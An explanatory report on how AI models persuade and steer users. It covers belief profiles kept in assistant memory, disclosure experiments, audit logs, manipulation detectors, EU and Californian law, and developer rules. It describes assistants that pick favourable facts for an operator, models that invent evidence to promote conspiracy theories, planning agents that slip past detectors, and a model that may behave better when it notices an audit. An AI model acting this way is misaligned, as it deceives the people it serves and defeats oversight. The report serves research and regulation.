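Knowing that the other side is an AI might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and some to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued for the opposite view. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and changed their minds more.

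Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they think they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade.

The researchers tested this explanation experimentally. When they told participants that the AI could change its position, or gave them the goal of persuading it, the participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a single message they couldn't answer. Tomaino gives no effect sizes in this account, so it is hard to tell how much of an AI's persuasive power comes from people's reluctance to argue.

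Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when they believed an AI had written them (summarized in Stanford University, 2025). They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. Telling users that an AI is trying to persuade them contradicts the last of these beliefs, which may be why it works when telling them only that a message comes from an AI doesn't.

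The COVID-19 experiment doesn't fit this account well. Its participants saw the AI as less neutral, and they reported arguing about as much with it as with the supposed human. Perhaps people defend a belief that matters to them against anyone, but give way to an AI about when to exercise because they don't care much about the question. Conversations about an insurance plan or a local car ban probably fall between these cases.

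### Warning people about AI in general

A general warning doesn't depend on an operator admitting anything. Orchinik and Rand tested one on 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Before the conversation, participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the first experiment, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

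Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), which was only about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Views shifted much more on some topics than on others, so neither figure is necessarily typical.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model had instructions to argue for. This specific warning reduced the shift by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the extra detail. The result still suggests that much of the protection in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment may have come from reminding people that the AI could have an agenda.

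The warnings had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI overall. Orchinik and Rand take this to mean the protection was specific to political persuasion. But a warning about all language models can't help the resident tell a slanted assistant from an honest one. If the warning led her to give a neutral assistant's good evidence about the shops half the weight it deserved, it would have left her worse informed. Neither experiment included an honest assistant for comparison.

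DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) demonstrate this drawback in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. GPT-4.1, instructed to remain truthful, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

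The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34% to 22%. People who read the strongest warning also argued more, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Democrats read that the model's training data leaned right, and Republicans read that it leaned left. Both claims can't be true, yet persuasion fell in both parties. A warning can therefore work without being true, and someone could also use one to make people ignore an accurate assistant. "Protection" in these experiments means only that people changed their views less, and none of the experiments shows that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

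### When knowing the aim made little difference

One result in *Just the facts* seems to contradict the case for disclosing persuasive intent. In one version of the debunking conversations, the researchers told 132 participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, and the difference was not statistically detectable. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't weaken the effect either.

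The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, and could easily have missed a reduction of a third. But the researchers estimated at least a 97% chance that the open version kept half or more of the standard effect, so a reduction as large as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's is unlikely.

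There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- **The aim was already obvious.** Someone who has just described a conspiracy theory and then reads a rebuttal doesn't need a notice to see what the AI is doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on sponsored posts in which disclosure added little when the intent to persuade was already clear.
- **The evidence was less balanced.** Contested policies have decent arguments on both sides, so it is useful to know that a speaker will present only one. If nearly all the evidence is against a conspiracy theory, knowing the speaker's aim gives people less reason to discount it.
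- **The notices were different.** Participants in *Just the facts* learned that the AI wanted to change their minds, but not that it had orders to hide this.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The experiment on economic beliefs is some evidence against the second one, because a warning reduced persuasion even though the AI was defending the consensus among economists. But that warning described the AI as politically biased, which may put people off more than an open attempt to persuade them. A better test would use the same wording for a conspiracy theory and a contested policy, and tell some participants only about the aim and others about the concealment too.

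### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr summarize it, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The article doesn't prescribe a particular design. The insurance company could meet this duty with one line at the top of the chat, though the Act separately bans certain manipulative practices. The customer would learn that she was talking to an AI, which she almost certainly knew already, but not that the company had told it to recommend a particular plan.

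The EU's rule for political adverts, Regulation 2024/900, is stricter. It requires adverts to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data to target an advert, viewers must also be able to learn the main criteria and the logic behind the targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they suggest it as a better model for regulating persuasive AI than labels on AI-generated content.

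Suppose the resident lives in the EU and the campaign for the car ban sends her an advert about thriving shops because its data show that she worries about shops. The advertising regulation would require the campaign to explain why she received the advert. If the campaign's chatbot raised the same point for the same reason, these two laws would require it only to make clear that she was talking to an AI.

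The advertising rule would also need adapting for belief maps. Advertisers mostly use personal data to decide who sees a fixed message. An assistant with a belief map is already talking to the user and decides which argument to give that person. The explanation would have to cover each choice of argument, and a single statement at the start of the chat would miss most of them.

### What a useful notice would contain

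A notice about a belief map should cover what the assistant has recorded, whose aim it serves, and why it chose this argument for this user. The resident's might read:

> The campaign for the car ban runs this assistant and has instructed it to win your support. Its notes from March record that you lean against the ban, but would probably support it if the shops kept their trade. It has therefore chosen examples of towns where takings rose after a ban and left out towns where they fell.

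With this notice, the resident could correct the record if she had changed her mind since March. She would also know that the campaign had selected the evidence, and could ask for the towns it had left out. The notice would direct her to the one gap in the evidence, whereas a general warning would give her a reason to distrust everything the assistant told her, including the parts that were fair.

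Researchers haven't yet tested a notice like this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure came closest in describing the aim and the method, but their chatbot had no personal record to disclose. In the virtual-reality experiment, telling people about the body signals didn't clearly reduce the chatbot's effect on their opinions. Knowing that an AI is using personal data may therefore do little to protect people unless they can also see how the data changed what it told them.

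A test of the full notice should measure how well people choose, as well as how far their views shift. Participants could talk to either an honest assistant or a slanted one, then choose between insurance plans, one of which clearly suits them best. A good notice would lead more people to the best plan when the assistant was slanted, without making them ignore the honest one.

The notice would also have to be short enough to read. One practical option is to state the aim at the start of the chat and put a link beside each argument to the reason for using it. Many people would never open the links, but journalists and regulators could.

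Even a complete and honest notice would leave the campaign with some advantage because it would still choose what to investigate, as in the economists' model. Disclosure can keep her from mistaking selected evidence for a fair summary, but it doesn't give her the missing evidence.

### False notices and unwritten aims

All of this depends on the notice being true. In their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr wrote the notice, quoted the chatbot's real instructions in it and displayed it outside the chatbot's control. In ordinary use, the operator that instructs the assistant might also write the notice, and could describe a sales assistant as a neutral adviser.

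Participants who read the disclosure of the campaign's intent changed their views less, found its methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign that voluntarily disclosed its aim would therefore be at a disadvantage against a rival that kept quiet, which gives operators a reason not to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

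A notice that falsely promises neutrality could be worse than no notice, because it might make an assistant more persuasive. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who saw their partner as more neutral also tended to change their beliefs more. But the experiment only measured how neutral the partner seemed, so researchers would need to vary the promise itself to test whether it has this effect.

An operator could also publish its real instructions without revealing that it wants the assistant to sell something. The insurance company might write a neutral prompt but train its model on conversations in which customers bought its plan, or use a reward model to pick the replies most likely to lead to a sale.

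Sometimes even the operator wouldn't know how its assistant was influencing users. If a model has learned from users' ratings to flatter certain people, there is no sponsor or instruction to disclose. To write a useful notice, someone would first have to test the model and then describe what it did, for example that it recommended the company's own plan to 80% of customers, including many whom another plan would have suited better.

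## What can logs, memory controls and privacy law do?

Whoever writes a truthful notice about the resident's map has to know what her assistant has recorded about her and how it used the record. The large AI companies now let users see much of what their assistants remember, but far less of how those memories shape the answers.

### What the main assistants remember

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Meta's help pages describe four rather different systems:

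| Assistant | What it can draw on | What the user can see and change | What deletion may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail | A summary she can correct, and sources under some answers | A saved memory can outlast the chat it came from |
| Claude | Topics saved during chats; politics and religious beliefs only if she opts in | Every saved topic, which she can read, edit, delete or export | Memories outlast the chats they came from |
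| Gemini | Past chats and "personalized insights" generated from them | A new memory summary she can edit | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, disconnected from her account |
| Meta AI | Saved details, profile data, and interests based on her activity across Meta's products | Saved details, which she can delete | It may still mention a deleted detail that came up recently |

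Gemini's memory summary began to appear in November 2026. Google officially offers it to US adults on a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the US (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

The companies also keep the chats themselves for different lengths of time. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that ordinary chats stay until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

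Anthropic's default only partly solves the resident's problem. Claude doesn't save users' politics unless they ask it to, but it does save everyday facts about the people and places in their lives. It could leave out her view of the car ban and still remember that her brother runs a café in the town centre and that she worries about parking charges. Those two facts nearly reveal what would change her mind. If she turns on sensitive topics, Claude shows her a notice each time it saves one, so she at least knows when it has added to her map.

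Assistants differ in whether they let users see what they have inferred as well as what users told them. Anthropic says the list shows everything Claude remembers. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details, including some from sources it doesn't display individually. It also warns that the sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. So an inference about the resident could affect ChatGPT's answers without ever appearing on her screen.

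Neither company's help page describes a label that separates a user's own statements from the assistant's guesses. An entry such as "worried about local shops" could be either. A label would help because people miss errors in records of their own opinions, as the choice-blindness experiments found, and they have more reason to doubt a guess than their own words. Meta AI's memory also mixes the two. MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'* quotes Meta as saying that the assistant remembers what users tell it to remember and also picks up details from context.

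Meta's newer assistant, a personal agent called Muse, seems to record much more. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports on internal instructions for keeping continuously updated dossiers that map users and their contacts. The contacts include people who don't use Muse, so the resident's brother could have an entry he has never seen. Meta presents privacy as central to Muse, according to Fried's *Meta's new motto* (2026).

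Users can also move their records from one company to another. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* suggests a prompt that asks a rival assistant to list every memory it has stored and anything else it has learned about the user. Google's *Make the switch* describes a similar method for Gemini. The resident then doesn't have to explain herself again, but she has two records to correct. The same prompt would also let an abusive partner with a few minutes at her unlocked laptop copy the whole record.

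### Why deleting a record doesn't stop new inferences

If the resident deletes the entry about her view of the ban but keeps her old chats, the assistant may work out her view again. OpenAI notes that if someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. To remove a fact completely, she would have to check the summary, her saved memories, her chats, her files and any connected apps.

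She could delete all of that and still reveal her view in the next conversation. If she asks how her brother's café could survive a car ban, any capable model will guess which way she leans, just as models often guessed the US students' politics from their ordinary chats. Memory controls therefore limit how long a company can use what she said, but a model can still infer her views from a new conversation.

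*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users a model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates appear beside the chat and update after each message. Chen, Wu and colleagues built it using a version of Llama 2, an open model that is now several generations old. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the estimates from the numbers inside the model as it processed a conversation.

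A user could also fix an estimate at a chosen value. The system then pushed the model's internal state in that direction, and the answers changed accordingly. The 19 participants in a study generally liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control. Some discovered biased behaviour by changing an estimate and asking the same question again. Fixing an estimate gives users stronger control than deleting a memory, because it acts on what the model infers now, regardless of what it has stored.

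The study was small and didn't test whether the dashboard protects anyone from persuasion. Its four attributes are also demographic, not cruxes. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* later altered a model's estimate of a user's intent, which is closer to what a steering assistant would use but still isn't a crux. Before a dashboard could show the resident "probably opposes the ban because of the shops", researchers would need conversations from many people whose cruxes they already knew, and a new probe for each kind of belief.

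A probe can also mislead, because a model's internal numbers may contain information about the user that the model doesn't use in a particular answer. A better test is to change the estimate and check whether the answer changes. Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this, so users of a commercial assistant would depend on the company to build the dashboard and show them the true readings.

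### What a log would have to contain

A transcript of the resident's conversation shows three towns where takings rose after a car ban. It doesn't show whether the assistant knew of others. To reveal steering, a log would need several more entries:

| Entry | Example for the resident | What it shows an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Her map at the time | Leans against the ban; crux is the shops' trade | Whether the assistant aimed at her crux |
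| The operator's instructions | Win support for the ban | Who chose the conclusion |
| The exact model, and any model that scores its replies | Version and settings | Where to look for aims that nobody wrote down |
| The options considered | Twelve towns: takings rose in seven and fell in five | What the assistant could have told her |
| The argument chosen | Three towns, all with rising takings | What it left out |

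Even this log wouldn't prove much on its own, because an assistant that picked three of the twelve towns at random would pick three favourable ones about 16% of the time. The chance of this happening with all of five residents would be about 1 in 10,000. An auditor therefore needs logs from many users with different maps, to see whether those users heard different facts that all favoured the ban.

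The list of options can be incomplete too. An assistant that searches the web leaves a record of what it found, but one that answers from its training leaves no record of the towns it didn't mention. Asking it afterwards for its reasons may not help, because models are poor at naming the cruxes of their own forecasts. The auditor could instead replay the conversation with the same model and the same map, first with the operator's instructions and then with neutral ones, and compare the evidence in the two answers. An aim that came from training would affect both answers, so the auditor would also have to try maps of people on the other side.

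The company that runs the model should record the instructions itself, because an operator that would misdescribe its assistant in a notice could also edit its logs. Existing business logs also have gaps. According to Anthropic, the audit log on Claude's Enterprise plan records when an organization's owners turn memory on or off, but not when a member edits a memory. A log meant to reveal steering would have to record every change to a map and who made it, because someone could alter the map to influence the person.

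### The log is a belief profile too

A log like this is more sensitive than the map alone, because it records which arguments the resident heard and how her view changed afterwards. It is also useful to a persuader, since a company that logged every attempt to change its users' minds would have the data to train a reward model like the one in the *Levers* study.

There are several ways to reduce the danger, and each of them leaves something exposed:

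| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the map on the user's device | A single breach that exposes everyone | Whatever the device sends to a model in the cloud; the device itself |
| Deleting maps and logs after a month | Using what she said in March to persuade her in June | Steering within one conversation, and evidence that auditors needed |
| Separating the questions from any system that sells or recommends | Choosing facts to fit her crux | Clues in the requests that pass between the two systems |
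| Letting outsiders audit a sample | Slanting that the operator conceals | The beliefs of the people in the sample |

Splitting the work between two programs does the most to protect against steering itself. One program could ask the resident about her views and keep the map. It would then send the other a request such as "how have car bans affected shops, in every town with data?", without her name, her leaning or what would change her vote. The second program would lack the information to choose which towns to leave out for her in particular. It could still leave out the same towns for everybody, and the request reveals that someone cares about shops. But in the insurance example, hiding prices from one customer and hospitals from another would become much harder.

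This only works if different organizations control the two programs, or if someone outside can check the barrier between them, because the campaign for the car ban has no reason of its own to keep the resident's answers behind that barrier.

Auditors can check for slanted conversations by reading a relatively small sample. If an assistant slants 2% of its conversations and the auditor can recognize each case, a random sample of 149 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the assistant has ten thousand users or ten million. If it slants one conversation in a thousand, the sample has to be about 3,000. Auditors could avoid reading real people's beliefs by inventing users and maps of what would change their minds, though a model that detected the test might behave better during it. It would be sensible to use invented users for most of the audit and a small, quickly deleted sample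 of real logs to check that the assistant treats real people the same way.

### How well automatic detectors work

No auditor could read every conversation, so software that could find the suspicious ones would help. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, tested intent-aware prompting, in which a language model first summarizes what each speaker seems to be trying to achieve. It then reads the summaries alongside the conversation and judges whether the assistant is manipulative.

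The conversations were between AI assistants and simulated users who faced eight kinds of decision, from what to eat for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. About a fifth of the assistants had instructions to guide the user to a decision against the user's own goals. The detector either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, with scores above a low threshold counting as manipulation:

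| | Yes or no | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative assistants missed | 73% | 20% |
| Honest assistants wrongly flagged | 0.2% | 2% |

Yes-or-no detection worked best on financial decisions, where it still missed almost half of the manipulative assistants. Pi and colleagues suggest that misleading claims about investments and pressure to act are easier to spot than manipulation about friendships or ethics. The scores produced the most false alarms on the question of reporting wrongdoing, where they flagged 7% of the honest assistants. Pi and colleagues chose the threshold that performed best, so results might be worse on new conversations.

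A false-alarm rate of 2% is too high for checking individual chats. If one conversation in a thousand is manipulative, then among 100,000 conversations the detector would flag 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and about 2,000 honest ones. Only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, and the resident would soon learn to ignore them.

The same detector could be much more useful for checking an operator. If a company's assistant manipulates everyone it talks to, the detector should flag about 40 conversations in a sample of 50, compared with one in 50 for an honest assistant, so an auditor could easily tell them apart. But an assistant that targets only a few vulnerable people would be flagged almost as rarely as an honest one.

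More skilful manipulation was also harder to detect. Assistants that planned their strategy got lower manipulation scores, yet after one extra exchange simulated users accepted 36% of their recommendations, compared with 6% for assistants without a plan. Real people might react differently, but the result fits PUPPET's finding that detectors' scores were a poor indicator of how far people's beliefs had moved.

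The resident's assistant would probably pass. It is polite, it doesn't frighten her, and everything it says about the three towns is true. A detector that checks only the conversation would miss the five towns where takings fell. With the list of options from the log, the detector could compare those options with the ones in the conversation, which is much easier than making a vague judgement about tone.

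### What the GDPR protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives part of a belief map special protection. Article 9 forbids processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, the most relevant being the person's explicit consent. The resident's view of a council proposal is probably a political opinion. The insurance customer's wish for a low price is not, but her choice of hospital might reveal something about her health, which Article 9 also covers.

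Article 9 can also cover data from which sensitive information can be inferred. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption rule that required some officials' declarations, including their partners' names, to be published online. The court held that Article 9 covers such data because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, notes about the café and parking charges might become protected data once an assistant uses them to infer how the resident will vote.

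A company's "legitimate interests" are not among Article 9's exceptions, so it can't rely on its ordinary business interests to process data of this kind. Google names consent as its legal basis for Gemini's Memory feature in the EU and UK, but lists legitimate interests as its basis for customizing its services, for example by using past conversations. If those conversations reveal political opinions, Google would need explicit consent or another Article 9 exception.

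The campaign group might have one, because Article 9 lets non-profit bodies with a political aim process such data about their members and people in regular contact with them, as long as they have suitable safeguards and don't pass the data on without consent. A resident who talks to the campaign's assistant every week might count as being in regular contact.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5 of the GDPR, may protect her more. It requires organizations to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the resident told a general assistant her crux to get help thinking, and its owner then used it to win her vote for a client, the new purpose would be hard to defend as compatible. But the rule would not stop the campaign's own assistant from using her answers to persuade her if it told her so from the start and she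 explicitly agreed, so it mainly requires open persuaders to disclose their purpose.

The GDPR also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, including what a company has inferred about her, and a right to have errors corrected. Her right to move data to another company covers only what she provided. She couldn't use any of these rights to find out which towns the assistant left out, because those are facts about other places.

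In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. The exception would not cover a map that deliberately records political opinions.

California's Consumer Privacy Act is unusually clear that inferences count as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological tendencies. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even if the businesses generated them internally. If the resident lived in California, she could ask the insurance company what its assistant had inferred about her. She may not be able to have the inferences deleted, because her right to deletion covers data a business collected from her. The Act applies mainly to larger for-profit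 businesses, so it usually wouldn't cover a non-profit campaign for a car ban.

### What the AI Act's ban on manipulation covers

Privacy law governs the record. Article 5 of the EU AI Act governs the influence itself, and has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban on manipulative techniques has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

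1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A campaign assistant that posed as neutral while hiding five towns from a resident might well meet the first two conditions, and it would meet the third if she changed her vote because of it. The fourth is harder to meet, because a vote for a car ban isn't obviously a harm to her or to anyone else, and many people would call it a benefit. The Act protects people from harmful decisions, but the resident's complaint is that someone else made the decision for her.

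Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its severity depends on factors such as scale, duration and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose. Under this approach, the insurance company runs a greater risk than the campaign. A regulator can measure the harm to a customer who loses access to the hospital treating her or pays thousands of euros too much. Overpaying by ten euros a month probably isn't a significant harm, even if a million other customers do too, though a regulator could argue otherwise because the guidelines take scale into account.

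The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm, so it could in principle apply to a model that learned from users' ratings how to exploit them. A separate part of Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Having a crux, a belief that would change one's mind on a question if it changed, is not one of those vulnerabilities. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not change either ban.

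Proving a breach would be difficult without the kind of log described above. The resident would have to show that she would have voted differently if the assistant had told her about the other five towns, and she has no reason to suspect that it had information about them. Article 50 entitles her to know that she is talking to an AI, but not to see the facts it selected from.

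## Can training and rules of conduct stop a model from steering?

The law may well allow the campaign's assistant to hide five towns from the resident. But the assistant probably runs on a model trained by a large AI company, which can set stricter rules than the law. If the model refused to pick facts to suit its operator, the campaign's instructions would matter much less.

### What developers ask of their models

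OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 2026 version rests on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask it to take a side, but it should not take a side just because it thinks they want to hear that side.

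So the campaign can switch off the objective default by telling the assistant to argue for the car ban. However, OpenAI promised in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found these red lines unchanged. These red lines don't specify whether telling the resident about three favourable towns out of twelve is manipulation.

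The 2025 version also instructed the model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. The resident's case fits that description quite well, except that the agenda is the campaign's, not the model's. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits not to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions it places ahead of a conversation. This commitment doesn't cover assistants that others build on the same model.

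KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Spec has a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralizing or revealing private information, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where it can. This makes conversations smoother, but it is in tension with telling the resident why the assistant chose a particular argument for her.

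Another passage that Mowshowitz quotes would help her more. Under it, the model may raise things she might later wish she had considered, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as one she has made. If the assistant predicts from her map that good news about the shops would win her vote, it can tell her what happened to shops elsewhere, but it can't assume that she supports the ban.

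Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and uses it at several stages of training, according to *Claude’s new constitution*. Under *Claude’s Constitution*, Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. In doubtful cases, Claude can check whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If not, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution's honesty rules also cover false impressions created by selective framing or technically true statements.

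The disclosure test works well in the resident's case. The assistant would have to be comfortable telling her that it left out five towns because they might have put her off. But the test depends on the model accurately reporting why it chose its facts, and models are poor at identifying what their conclusions depend on. For example, a model that had learned flattery from users' ratings might sincerely describe itself as supportive.

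Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, though it acknowledges that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It thinks firm rules make most sense where errors would do severe harm or where the lack of a rule would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. An operator that earns money when customers choose its plan has such an incentive, so there is a good case for a firm rule against steering.

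Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a capability to measure. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory "critical capability level" in the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. This level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. King distinguishes harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities, from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest. The campaign's assistant falls between the two because it uses facts and evidence in the campaign's interest.

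OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, originally tracked persuasion as a capability. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped that category and said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As written, the limits on campaigning and lobbying would have barred the campaign group from using OpenAI's models for this purpose, but not the insurance company.

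| Developer's text | Main rule on influence | Does it cover a one-sided choice of true facts? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Support the user's own choices; stay objective unless asked to take a side; no targeted or large-scale manipulation | Yes by default; unclear once an operator asks for a side |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence people only in ways Claude would be comfortable disclosing | Yes, but Claude has to judge its own conduct |
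| Google DeepMind's framework | Track whether a model could cause severe harm through manipulation | Only if severe harm could follow |

None of the three appears to have a specific rule about what a user says would change their mind. OpenAI's section on memory comes closest, but it is mainly about using what the model knows to understand what the user wants.

### Whether models refuse to persuade

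A written rule works only if training makes the model follow it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' rules, found that GPT-4.1 did relatively poorly at avoiding political manipulation.

Rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between principles in such documents, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. For example, an operator's request to promote its own insurance plan creates a conflict between following the operator's instructions and giving the customer objective advice.

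The research organization FAR.AI has tested how readily models try to persuade people of harmful things. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to persuade a simulated user of 600 statements, from "cake is better than pie" to incitements to violent crime. They used another model to check whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Because the test measures only attempts, it can cover subjects on which trying to persuade real people would be unethical.

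The researchers repeated the test with newer models in February 2026. These are the results for statements encouraging plainly dangerous, illegal or unethical acts:

| Model | Year of test | Attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | About 60% to 90%, depending on the subject |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |
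| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Nearly all |

The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude show that developers can train models to refuse such requests. The results for Gemini show that progress can reverse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate at which Gemini Pro attempted persuasion fluctuated between releases with no overall trend. The rate also depended on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the harmful topics with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot. Google was already evaluating Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, so measuring the risk evidently didn't ensure that the model would refuse.

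Refusals of this kind wouldn't help the resident. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time when asked to promote conspiracy theories or to undermine human control. A local car ban is an ordinary controversial subject, and the leading models in the 2025 test nearly always tried to persuade on such subjects. Developers have good reasons to allow this, since students, speechwriters and campaigners want help arguing a case. A rule about how the model argues would protect the resident.

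### What an instruction to be accurate can do

One candidate is a rule that the model must tell the truth. Costello and colleagues tested it in their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, which involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that had instructions to argue either for it or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100:

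| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | Also fell |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised participants' belief in the theory about as easily as it lowered it. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without its ordinary safeguards, so they made no clear difference. Participants also rated the model that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as better. A developer that trained on users' approval would therefore not detect the problem from their ratings.

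Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't promote the theory and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did promote the theory, it still raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of the usual effect. The instruction therefore worked partly by weakening the model's arguments and partly by leading it to argue against the theory.

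The four newer models were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 still argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can evidently build a model that disobeys an instruction to mislead people. The previous version of Claude, Opus 4.5, had refused nearly every request to promote crimes, so Claude's results also suggest that refusing such requests doesn't ensure that a model will refuse to mislead people.

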